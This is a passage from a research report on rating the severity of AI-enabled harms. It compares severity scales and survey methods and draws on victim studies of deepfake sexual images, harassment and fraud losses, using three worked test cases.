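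The scale is now part of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale has 13 categories with five levels each. The three added categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or ability to know things), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Because the tracker rates incidents individually, it leaves out harms that build up across many events. Its "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a count of negligible financial losses will include many incidents in which nobody lost money.

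The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* notes that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

### The anchors in the Delphi survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) adapted the CSET and Mylius scales for a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels to show how much harm they expected by 2030.

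The full scale covers ten areas of harm. The four most relevant to the test cases have these anchors:

| Level | Financial loss | Privacy | Physical harm | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor injuries | None, up to moderately offensive content (minor profanity, slurs) |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Highly offensive content, up to harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
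| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people | 1–99 casualties | Targeted harassment, up to incitement to violence affecting thousands of people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Large-scale coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalisation |
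| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Breakdown of a society, up to a global breakdown of truth and trust |

The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but the research team raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

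The surveyed experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to AI risks and how responsible each group is for addressing them. One group, "affected stakeholders", consists of members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions but do not necessarily use the systems. It typically received 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability and 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI typically received 4 or 5 for responsibility. These ratings are the opinions of a panel that was 68% male and 79% European or North American, and that may have attracted people already worried about AI.

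### Scoring the three test cases

Readers can try the anchors on the test cases by treating each case as a single incident, as the MIT tracker does, and rating it in all four columns.

In the school case, nobody lost money or suffered a physical injury, so the financial and physical scores are both 1. For privacy, one rater might give a 2 because the classmate misused a photograph of an identifiable girl. Another might give a 1, reasoning that the photograph was already public and the body in the image is not hers, so no data leaked. The toxic-content score is harder to assign. A fake nude in a school group chat looks like targeted harassment, which is level 3, but the anchor for that level ends with "affecting thousands of people". If that phrase applies to harassment as well as incitement, a chat with thirty members falls far short. The anchor for level 2 also mentions thousands, so a strict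 rater could choose level 1, which covers minor profanity.

The telephone fraud scores 1 for financial loss because $8,000 is less than $10,000. Raters could disagree if the grandparent also pays $2,500 in overdraft fees and interest. Counting those costs as part of the anchor's "direct financial loss" raises the total to $10,500, which is level 2. Privacy scores 1 or 2, since the scammer copied one identifiable person's voice from a video clip. Physical harm scores 1, and so does toxic content, because the call was deceptive but not abusive.

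The official lost no money, suffered no injury and had no private information exposed, so each of those three harms scores 1. Toxic content scores 3 if the rater treats the thousand messages as one campaign of targeted harassment, but it may score 1 if the rater reads them one at a time and finds only slurs and profanity.

| Case | Financial | Privacy | Physical | Toxic content | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
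| Fake nude | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Cloned voice | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Abusive messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

A strict rater could therefore call all three cases negligible, while a less strict one would rank the fraud below the other two. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording about thousands of people, which is easy to fix. The lack of a column for distress is a more serious problem. The tracker's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation would let a rater record what happened to the 15-year-old, but the Delphi survey used the ten older categories.

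The anchors also depend mostly on the number of people hurt or the total loss. Raters consider whether damage is reversible only in the column for environmental damage, so no anchor for harm to people depends on whether the victim can recover.

Fixed dollar amounts also don't account for how much of a victim's savings a loss takes. If the retired person had $10,000 in savings, the fraud took four-fifths of it. The same share of $1 million is $800,000. The retired person's loss is negligible on this scale, while a millionaire's loss of $800,000 would be only one level higher. A developer with the data could correct this by also asking what share of a victim's savings a typical fraud takes.

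### Are harms at the same level equally bad?

The levels are meant for comparing harms within a category. "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories," Mylius writes. A 3 for toxic content and a 1 or 2 for financial loss therefore do not show that the fake nude is worse than the fraud.

Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own anchors. In the column for democratic norms, level 5 includes "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove. They suggest this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths at level 5 of the physical column. They had six experts think aloud while using the scale, and adjusted some thresholds, but they believe a proper solution would require a separate Delphi study of the scale.

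Even the columns for deaths and financial loss, which have the clearest numbers, rate equivalent harms at different levels. The scale rates 10,000 deaths as severe, but it rates a loss of $132 billion, their equivalent at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per statistical life, as catastrophic. California's catastrophe thresholds also fall at different levels, with 50 deaths at level 3 and $1 billion at level 4. On the generous reading of the toxic-content column, level 3 includes both a single death and a week of abusive email to one official.

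This affects the survey's results too. Each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk, covering all ten areas of harm. Two experts who both put 10% on "catastrophic" might have been thinking of different disasters, one much worse than the other. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easy to quantify.

The scale is most reliable for comparing harms within one column, such as when a developer assesses whether a new voice tool would allow larger frauds than the old one. The developer can't use it to decide whether to spend a limited safety budget on the voice tool or the photo editor, because that requires comparing financial loss with humiliation.

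### One image or a million

A severity score also depends on how much the rater counts as one event. The MIT tracker scores individual incidents, while the Delphi experts rated all the harm a type of risk might cause in five years. An $8,000 fraud is negligible as an incident, but 12.5 million such frauds total $100 billion, which reaches the top level. The experts gave each of the survey's 24 risks, including fraud and scams, more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The fraud category also included humiliating and sexual imagery, so the survey has no separate estimate for fake nudes.

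In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response by applying it to ten incidents. The procedure rates severity on a five-level scale. In one incident, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rated a single image at level 2 or 3 and the millions of images together at level 4 or 5.

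Elsewhere in the paper, however, they report that when they compared the whole episode with the scale's numerical descriptions, it scored 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. They seem to have based the higher rating on their own view of how bad the episode was. They explain that the scores fell short of 4 because the main harms, distress and loss of dignity, match none of the descriptions, and because the scale has no rule for combining several 3s into a higher level.

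To account for accumulated harm, Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period, as European rules already require banks to do with related computer failures. The length of the period greatly affects the total. At the peak rate of 6,700 images an hour, Grok's users would make about 160,000 in a day and more than a million in a week, so a developer should use the same period for every feature it compares.

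Gomez and colleagues also object that the existing scales don't account for who the victim is. A fake nude of a child gets the same score as one of an adult, though the law treats them differently. Gomez and colleagues propose a modifier that raises the score for vulnerable people, and point out that developers already try to predict age. Age prediction works better for users than for non-users, because a developer can estimate a subscriber's age from months of account activity but may have to guess a non-user's age from one photograph that someone else uploaded.

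The test covered only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have scored them differently. But the Delphi table has no descriptions for distress or dignity, regardless of who does the scoring.

### Ranking harms without numbers

The method in *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses only an ordinal ranking of severity levels, which puts them in order without fixing the distance between them. Vei and colleagues argue that people may readily agree that financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but not on whether the two steps are the same size.

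The data came from AIAAIC, one of the two incident collections that Li and colleagues used. Experts had made 816 annotations, recording the type of harm in each incident and the group harmed, such as users, workers, artists or vulnerable people.

1. Rank the groups from 1 to M according to how severe harm to them is, where M is the number of groups.
2. For one type of harm, such as physical harm, work out what share of the annotations falls on each group.
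3. Draw a curve that starts at zero. For each group in turn, move right by its share and up by 1/M.
4. Measure the area under the curve. The result, called AIH, lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means a more urgent type of harm.

Suppose there are three groups, and 20% of the physical harm falls on the lowest-ranked, 30% on the middle one and 50% on the highest. The area is then 0.6. If all the harm fell on the highest-ranked group, the area would be about 0.83.

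Vei and colleagues found that political and physical harms had the highest scores. They also report that the order of the harm types stayed stable when they changed the severity ranking or added errors to the annotations. This stability is the method's main benefit, because a team can use it without deciding how many times worse a fake nude is than an insult, and a few careless raters will not overturn the result.

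However, the method still treats every step between groups as the same size, because it depends on an average of ranks. When the curve joins its points with straight lines and the shares add up to one, the area is the average rank minus one half, all divided by the number of groups, M. With three groups, a type of harm that falls entirely on the middle group scores 0.5, and so does one that falls half on the lowest group and half on the highest. If harm to the highest group is far worse than harm to the middle one, the second type should come first, but the order of the groups alone doesn't indicate how far apart they are in severity.

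The method also ranks groups rather than injuries. If children belong to the highest-ranked group, a rude reply to a 15-year-old and a fake nude of her count equally, as long as both fall under the same type of harm. And because the method uses shares rather than counts, a type of harm with five incidents can outrank one with five hundred. The score therefore leaves out important information for a developer interested in gravity and scope. It could help a developer decide which harms to investigate first, much as the Guiding Principles do. But it can't show whether a harm outweighs a feature's benefits, and multiplying it by a number of incidents doesn't give an expected harm.

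### How people judge severity

Both the anchors and the rankings rely on somebody's opinion of what makes one harm worse than another. Social media companies faced this question before AI developers did, because their moderators have to decide which reported posts to handle first.

For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people over ten months and had them sort cards describing kinds of harmful content. Forty were experts in fields such as content moderation policy and mental health, and the other 12 were ordinary social media users. The researchers derived four types of harm from the results: physical, emotional, relational and financial. Relational harm is damage to a person's reputation or relationships, which fits the fake nude better than anything in the Delphi table. Emotional harm ranges from annoyance to trauma,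 with no levels defined in between.

Scheuerman and colleagues also identified eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm seems: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere. Several of these would distinguish the test cases from accidents or from each other. For example, the victim at the school is a child, and her case is the most urgent. The four columns of the Delphi table omit intent, urgency and vulnerability. But Scheuerman and colleagues do not turn their dimensions into a score, so a team using them would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

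*It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, a 2026 study of financial scams, shows that the types of harm are useful outside social media. The study applied the financial, emotional and relational definitions to victims' own posts and added a category for legal trouble. Its coders counted time spent on a scam as harm only if the victim described it as a hardship.

*Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) criticises the four types for relying on what users perceive rather than on observable features of the content, which makes harm difficult to measure. This is a problem before a release, when a developer can examine a tool's output but has no victims to ask. But a content-based measure would give an edited photograph the same rating whether it was a joke between friends or a disaster for the person in it.

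A larger study, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people in different countries agree about severity. It surveyed 1,696 adult Facebook users, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered 66 kinds of harmful content, including revenge porn and hate speech, and each participant saw a random half of them as imagined Facebook posts.

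Jiang and colleagues asked participants how much money they would fine the person who posted a piece of content, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Participants could enter any number, because the usual five-point scale would have limited the worst content to being five times as bad as the mildest. The researchers capped the top 5% of responses because some were extreme, such as a fine of 100 quadrillion dollars. They then rescaled each person's answers to a common range and averaged the fine and the removal budget to get a severity value for each kind of content in each country.

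In all eight countries, severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, which is evidence against treating the levels of a scale as evenly spaced. If each of five levels were three times as bad as the one below, the top level would be 81 times as bad as the bottom one. An average of ranks, like the one in AI Harmonics, would then greatly understate the worst harms.

However, Jiang and colleagues found that how people ranked kinds of content by severity varied significantly from one country to another. With only about 100 ratings for each kind of content in each country, some differences between neighbouring ranks are probably due to chance. But if a developer releases an image tool worldwide under a single severity ranking, that ranking is still likely to conflict with local opinion somewhere. The developer can set different restrictions in different countries, or apply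 the strictest ranking everywhere and accept that some users will find the tool too limited.

The money questions also measure something slightly different from severity. People set fines partly according to blame, so they may set a larger fine for a malicious post that hurts nobody than for a careless one that does serious harm. Participants imagined coming across the posts on Facebook, so their answers show how bad the content seems to an adult onlooker, who may rate a fake nude quite differently from the 15-year-old it depicts.

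## What victims of fake sexual images and harassment report

Victim-impact research uses surveys, interviews and records to collect accounts from people depicted in sexual images, who can describe effects that an onlooker would miss. Researchers use the term image-based sexual abuse for cases involving either real or fake images. It covers taking, making or sharing a sexual image of someone without their consent, and threatening to share one. Much of the research concerns real photographs and videos, because convincing fakes used to take skill and time to make. A developer estimating the harm of a fake nude therefore has to start with evidence about real images and then ask how much of it applies to fakes.

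### Interviews about real images

For *Revenge porn and mental health*, Bates (2017) interviewed 18 women who described themselves as survivors of "revenge porn", the sharing of sexual images without consent. The women, interviewed between February 2014 and January 2015, reported anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, suicidal thoughts and difficulty trusting people. In *‘I was just like an actual shadow of me old self’*, Huber describes emotional, physical and social effects from 17 more interviews with women. Studies of this size can identify kinds of harm but are too small to establish how often they occur.

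For *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 adults between November 2017 and July 2018, 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They found participants through paid Facebook advertisements, Facebook groups, Twitter and word of mouth, and a few through victim-support organisations. Of the participants, 67 were women and 51 were under 30. The interviewers asked open questions, so the results are themes rather than scores.

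Many participants said the abuse had divided their lives into before and after. A woman whom the researchers call Anna changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people wouldn't recognise her. Others cut themselves off from friends and family, left social media or stopped feeling safe in public. Many kept searching pornography sites and social media in case their images had reappeared. One man, Stephen, checked his phone so often that his work suffered. A threat alone could do serious damage. Louise took an overdose after a woman threatened to share sexual images of her, and at the time of the interview Louise still didn't know whether the woman would.

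McGlynn and colleagues found that the type of abuse did not determine how much harm a person suffered. People whose abuser was a stranger or a housemate described much the same harms as people whose abuser was a partner. This is a problem for a severity scale that gives every incident of one type the same level. But just under a third of the participants had also suffered domestic abuse, and it is hard to separate the effects of the images from those of the rest of the abuse.

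People who answer an advertisement for victims already consider themselves victims. Those who shrugged off the experience probably won't reply, and neither will those too distressed to talk about it. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how bad the harm can be, but a developer shouldn't treat the experiences they describe as typical.

### How many victims report harm

A survey of the general population avoids some of this selection. In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 22.6% said that, since they turned 18, someone had taken, digitally created, stolen or shared a sexual image of them without permission, or had threatened to share one.

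Each victim then answered questions about their most significant experience. At least one harm from a list was reported by 61.4%, and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health harm, while men were more likely to say that they were fine with what happened or found it funny or flattering. Some of the other 38.6% wrote in a harm of their own, and some declined to answer. But the list had no option for "no impact", and victims reported no impact in about three-quarters of the 274 written answers that the researchers coded.

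The same act therefore affects people very differently. Among 1,000 victims like those in the survey, about 330 would report harm to their mental health, nearly 400 would report none of the listed harms, and a few might be hurt as badly as Louise. A developer that assigns the act one "typical" severity will overlook the people it most needs to protect.

The percentages probably overstate the harm from an average incident, because more than half of the victims had experienced at least two of the five kinds of abuse and each described only the most significant experience. The figures also rely on victims' own judgment of what the abuse caused. Comparing victims with non-victims can help check that judgment, but the results conflict. In one study that Umbach and colleagues summarise, female victims had worse psychological wellbeing than other women, but there was no such difference among men.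 In another, male victims were over five times as likely as other men to have serious psychological symptoms overall. Even a clear difference would not prove that the images caused the symptoms, because an abusive relationship can lead to both.

The published harm figures combine all five kinds of abuse, so they don't show the harm from fakes alone. An earlier paper from the same survey, Umbach, Henry and colleagues' *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), counts deepfake pornography separately. In that paper, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. The paper covers how common the abuse is and what the public thinks of it, but doesn't cover how it affected victims.

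The 2.2% also covers only videos, because the follow-up questions about deepfakes were limited to them. In the same survey, 8.0% of respondents said that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. A still picture like the one of the 15-year-old would count toward the 8.0% but not the 2.2%. A company with a photo editor that relied on the lower figure would leave out still images, which are what its product makes.

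### Interviews about fake images

Research on deepfake victims is still scarce, and studies often group them with victims of other image abuse, according to the review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (2025). Flynn, Eaton and colleagues studied deepfake victims separately in *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026). In June 2024 they interviewed 15 Australian adults, 11 women and 4 men, who had had a fake sexual image of them made or shared, or had been threatened with this. They also interviewed 10 people who had made or shared such images. They recruited both groups through research panels and interviewed each person once, for 30 to 60 minutes.

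The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and withdrawal, much like the people in the earlier interviews. Stella drank heavily. Kim, who works with children in a small community, stopped using social media and worried that someone would report her to her employer. She also received threats against herself and her mother. Ashanti worried about how she would explain the image if it came up in an employer's background check.

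Other problems arose because the images were fake. Someone had posted fake images of a woman called Taylor to a page in her name on OnlyFans, a site known for selling subscriptions to sexual content. One of her managers followed the page. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side business. The man who sent Stella fake images insisted they showed her and that nobody else would be able to tell the difference. She dreaded having to convince a police officer otherwise: "How do I prove that's not me?"

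*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), which appears to draw on the same interviews, reports that creators most commonly sent the images directly to the victim, to the victim's friends or family, or to their own friends. The audience may be only a dozen people, but they may be the people whose opinions matter most to the victim. A developer that estimates severity from the number of views would rate these cases too low.

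### What teenagers do

Everyone in these studies was an adult, and the ten-country survey asked only about events since age 18. The closest evidence for the 15-year-old in the test case comes from research on young people. *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people*, a review by Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien (2025), found that the most common outcomes were shock, fear and shame. The worst included PTSD, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Some victims changed schools or moved home.

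Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The survey asked these 82 victims what they did about it, but did not measure their distress. It also asked everyone else what they would do. The answers from those aged 13 to 17 differ considerably:

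| Response | Non-victims who expected to do it (673 teenagers) | Victims who did it (45 teenagers) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 72% | 48% |
| Report the person to an app or platform | 55% | 39% |
| Report the person to the police | 51% | 30% |
| Report the person to the school | 45% | 34% |
| Ignore it | 9% | 21% |

The last column covers only 45 victims, so any figure in it could be wrong by 10 to 15 percentage points. The gaps for telling a parent and going to the police are probably too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain the gap for schools. Thorn also recruited under-18s through their parents or guardians, who had to consent. A teenager hiding an image from a parent may not have wanted to mention it in a survey the parent had approved.

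Many adults also keep the abuse to themselves. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had neither told anyone nor reported it. A developer that receives few complaints about its image tool therefore has little evidence of how many people the tool has hurt.

### Does a fake hurt less than a real image?

A developer might rate fake images as less severe than real ones because the body in the picture isn't the victim's. Nobody has exposed a private moment, and the victim can truthfully deny that the picture shows her. A 16-year-old girl in Thorn's survey thought the panic would end once everyone knew it was a deepfake: "It's not actually you, so there's no pressure." Of the 102 respondents who thought that deepfake nudes do no harm, 28% gave a similar reason. The argument may grow stronger as people learn how easy fakes are to make and trust images less.

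However, a truthful denial helps only if people believe it. The girl's classmates may treat her the same way whether the photograph is real or they only think it is. If they do doubt it, she still has to discuss her body with teachers, parents and perhaps the police to prove that the photograph is fake. Being careful doesn't protect her either, because the classmate needed only an ordinary picture. Even people who know that the image is fake can pass it around, joke about it and look at her differently.

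Members of the public see a modest difference between real and fake sexual images. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents in the ten countries whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a real image without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person. Secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake, though part of this gap may reflect the intrusion of the filming itself. Like the fines in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, these ratings come mostly from onlookers and may partly reflect blame.

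Asking people to imagine themselves as the victim comes closer. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly objected to anyone making such images without their consent, and objected even more to sharing them. But the teenagers in Thorn's survey were poor at predicting what they would do as victims, and adults may be no better at predicting how they would feel.

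Outsiders' judgments can also depend on who the victim is. Flynn and colleagues describe a study in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in which participants thought deepfakes harmed men less than women, and Black women less than white or Asian women. The ten-country survey gives some support to the judgment about men, since women in it reported more harm. But some Black women may be harmed more than white or Asian women, not less. Amara, one of the women McGlynn and colleagues interviewed, received racist abuse as well as sexual insults after her images spread. A developer that asks raters to score fake images may build these biases into its severity scale.

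Flynn and colleagues conclude that deepfakes cause harms beyond those usually associated with image-based abuse, mainly the burden of proving that the image is fake. Their evidence supports the claim that this burden exists, but they compared their 15 victims with the published literature, not with a matched group of people depicted in real images. Victims of fakes can carry this extra burden but be spared other distress, such as knowing that strangers have watched a real intimate moment, so an additional kind of harm doesn't mean the total harm is greater.

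The interviews by McGlynn and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because very few of their participants had been depicted in altered images. A proper test would compare victims of real and fake images who were similar in age, in their relationship to the perpetrator and in the audience that saw the image. It would measure their distress on the same scale at the same interval after the event. The ten-country survey may already contain some of the necessary data, since each victim was asked which acts their worst experience involved.

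Until someone makes that comparison, a developer has no good basis for rating fakes a severity level lower. The evidence better supports rating fakes differently from one another, depending on whether viewers believe the image, who sees it and whether anyone can stop it spreading. A private image that its maker deletes an hour later is very different from one shared in a school group chat, though the same tool can produce both.

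A visible "made with AI" label would help a victim like Stella prove that the picture isn't her, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Someone can crop out the label, and in a 2021 study that Umbach and colleagues cite, people considered deepfake pornography highly harmful even when it was labeled. Flynn and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people kept relying on deepfakes after learning they were fabricated.

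### What deletion can't restore

Deleting an intimate image doesn't fully undo the harm to the victim, since other people may keep copies and will remember what they saw. Maya, a participant in the study by McGlynn and colleagues, expected some of her images to stay online for the rest of her life.

Even complete deletion might not end the fear, because the victim can't know that it was complete. Ashanti said she would have liked the reassurance that her image was gone, but that nobody could guarantee it once a few people had received it. Kim, who didn't know how far her image had travelled, said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." Flynn and colleagues compare this with "continuous traumatic stress", a concept developed to describe people living under continuing threat of political violence. PTSD is a response to an event that is over, but a victim's image may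 reappear, so constantly checking for it is a reasonable response to a continuing danger.

Platforms can compute a digital fingerprint of a known image and block matching uploads. Flynn and colleagues recommend this, and it should reduce how often a victim has to find and report the same picture. But it works only on platforms that use it, and it doesn't reach copies on people's phones. It also can't detect a new fake of the same person. Someone with access to the image tool can make one in minutes, so a victim could be targeted again even if every copy of the first image were deleted.

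For every response listed in the ten-country survey, victims who had tried it were more likely to call it unhelpful than helpful. The most common reason for making a formal report was to have the images taken down, given by 36.3% of those who reported.

Victims do not necessarily stay distressed for life. McGlynn and colleagues report that Anna, who called the experience "torture for the soul", also spoke of rebuilding herself, and that others were determined to use their experience to support fellow victims. Both major interview studies collected accounts at a single point in time, so they give no basis for estimating how quickly the distress fades, or for whom. It may last for months or decades. A developer should therefore rate the distress separately from the loss of control over the image, which is close to irreversible once other people have it.

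### Victims who never find out

Some people never learn that a fake image of them exists. One of the men who admitted to Flynn and colleagues that he had taken part in this abuse said he and his friends hadn't really cared about the woman's side of it, because they assumed it would never come back to her. Victims who never find out feel no distress about the image, and surveys of victims can't count them.

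A woman who never learns about a fake sexual image of herself may still be worse off because of it. If Taylor's manager had kept quiet about the OnlyFans page, Taylor might have lost a promotion without knowing why. McGlynn and colleagues also distinguish the wrong of using someone's image sexually without consent from the harm that follows from it. On their view, the woman in the friends' picture has been wronged even if no harm follows.

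Surveys miss victims who never discover that someone has made a fake of them, so they understate the number of victims. They also measure distress only among people who found out. If a developer multiplies the number of fakes its tool produces by the average distress in a survey, it will attribute distress to many people who feel none. The developer needs a separate estimate of how often victims discover the image, and it should count loss of reputation and violation of consent separately from distress.

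### A thousand messages to one person

In the third test case, a local official receives a thousand messages. If all of them are ordinary insults and a rater scores them one at a time, each will get the lowest score, and no later step in the assessment will combine those scores into a high one. Yet the official may stop opening email, avoid public meetings and eventually resign.

The total could be much worse than the individual messages suggest. At 20 seconds each, a thousand messages take more than five and a half hours to read. The official can't safely delete them unread, because ten of them may contain a threat that the police need to see. A text generator has worded each message differently, so one angry resident can look like a thousand, and the official may conclude that the whole town wants them gone.

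The interviews about images support this account only indirectly. Heather, a participant in the study by McGlynn and colleagues, felt apprehensive at every new email or message in case it was news that someone had shared her images. An official may feel much the same when opening an inbox after a week of abuse. But Heather feared one specific disclosure, and her experience can't show how many insults it takes to make someone leave office.

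The law has long treated harassment as a series of acts. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a "course of conduct", which requires conduct on at least two occasions when there is a single victim. But a safety test that counts how often a model writes a forbidden message treats each message as a separate event. Multiplying the result by a thousand doesn't account for the repetition, because if the harm of one insult is rounded to zero, the total is still zero.

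A better unit is everything that a user generates about one person over a fixed period, such as a week. This also changes which safeguards look useful. Suppose the official would put up with a hundred messages but would resign over a thousand. A filter that blocks the nastiest tenth would still let 900 of the thousand through, while a limit on the number of messages about one person could prevent the resignation. A developer can apply such a limit when the requests all come from one account and mention the same name.

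The volume limit would not catch everyone. The resident could leave the name out and add it later, open several accounts, or run an open model at home. If a thousand residents each generated one insult, no single account would look unusual. The limit could also block legitimate campaigning, since a group may want help writing hundreds of polite letters to the same official. The developer has to consider content and volume together, and accept that it will miss some harassment and block some legitimate use.

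Adding up outputs can overstate the harm from fake images. If the classmate makes fifty similar fakes of the 15-year-old and posts them all in one afternoon, she is probably worse off than if he had posted one, but not fifty times worse, because the first did most of the damage. Image totals, such as the hourly figures for Grok, also don't show how many people were hurt. For fake nudes, a developer should first count the people depicted, then estimate how much harm each further image adds.

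## What victims of fraud and impersonation lose

Fraud victims can usually state their loss in dollars, which makes the severity of fraud look easier to grade than that of a fake nude or a week of abuse. Government agencies also collect far more data on fraud than on either of those harms. But their totals count only money, and the same loss may ruin one victim and barely inconvenience another.

### What the official figures count

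The two main American sources are complaint systems. The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people report online crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, collects reports of all kinds of consumer fraud from victims and nearly 180 other sources. One of those sources is the FBI's center, so a developer who added the two totals would count some reports twice.

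The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and losses of $20.877 billion, an average of $20,699 per complaint. Losses were 26% higher than in 2024. These totals include hacking and crimes against businesses, though fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025.

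The median loss in the FTC's data was only $497 in 2024, meaning that about half of victims lost less than that. For imposter scams, in which the scammer pretends to be someone the victim trusts, the median was $700 in 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

The FBI's average is more than 40 times the FTC's overall median. The two agencies cover different crimes, but most of the gap probably comes from a small number of very large losses, which raise an average but hardly affect a median. The FTC attributes the recent growth in its total largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The $8,000 fraud in the test case is less than half the FBI's average but 16 times the FTC's median. A developer needs the average to estimate total losses and the median to describe an ordinary victim, but neither shows what happens to the people who lose the most.

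Most victims never appear in these figures. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for unreported cases, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. Under-reporting can also distort estimates of severity. If people complain mainly about large losses, the average reported loss is higher than the average victim's loss, even though the reported total is far too low.

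The FBI's results by age show a steep rise. The averages here are its losses divided by its complaints:

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67.1 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563.1 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
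| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The table omits more than a fifth of complaints because people don't have to give their age. Among those aged 60 and over, 12,444 lost more than $100,000 each. In the FTC's data, people aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion in 2025 and younger adults $2.3 billion, according to *New FBI Report* (2026) from AARP, an American organisation for older people.

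Median losses rise less steeply with age, from about $417 for people in their 20s to $1,000 for people in their 70s in 2024. AARP attributes the increase partly to the fact that older people tend to have more to lose. Among older adults, scams that began with a telephone call had the highest median loss, at $2,210, compared with $650 for those that began on social media, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

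### $8,000 from two different people

If older people lose more partly because they have more, a dollar figure reflects the victim's wealth as well as the harm. If the grandparent in the test case has $20,000 in savings, the fraud takes 40% of it. The same fraud would take 0.4% of the savings of someone with $2 million.

If two people with savings of $20,000 and $2 million each lose $8,000 to fraud and leave the rest untouched at 4% interest a year, the wealthier person is back to $2 million in a little over five weeks. The other needs 13 years to get back to $20,000, and a retired person may not live that long. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, the loss is about 127 times as bad for the person with $20,000.

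Both losses count as negligible on a severity scale whose lowest level covers losses under $10,000, like the one in the Delphi survey. Such a scale can also rank two frauds in the wrong order. If a scammer takes $12,000 from the millionaire and $8,000 from the person with $20,000, the millionaire's loss gets the higher rating, although it is only 0.6% of their savings.

A developer that ranked age groups by dollars lost would put victims in their 20s near the bottom. Their median loss in 2025 was $305, lower than for older groups, but *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* points out that many young victims have little in savings to fall back on.

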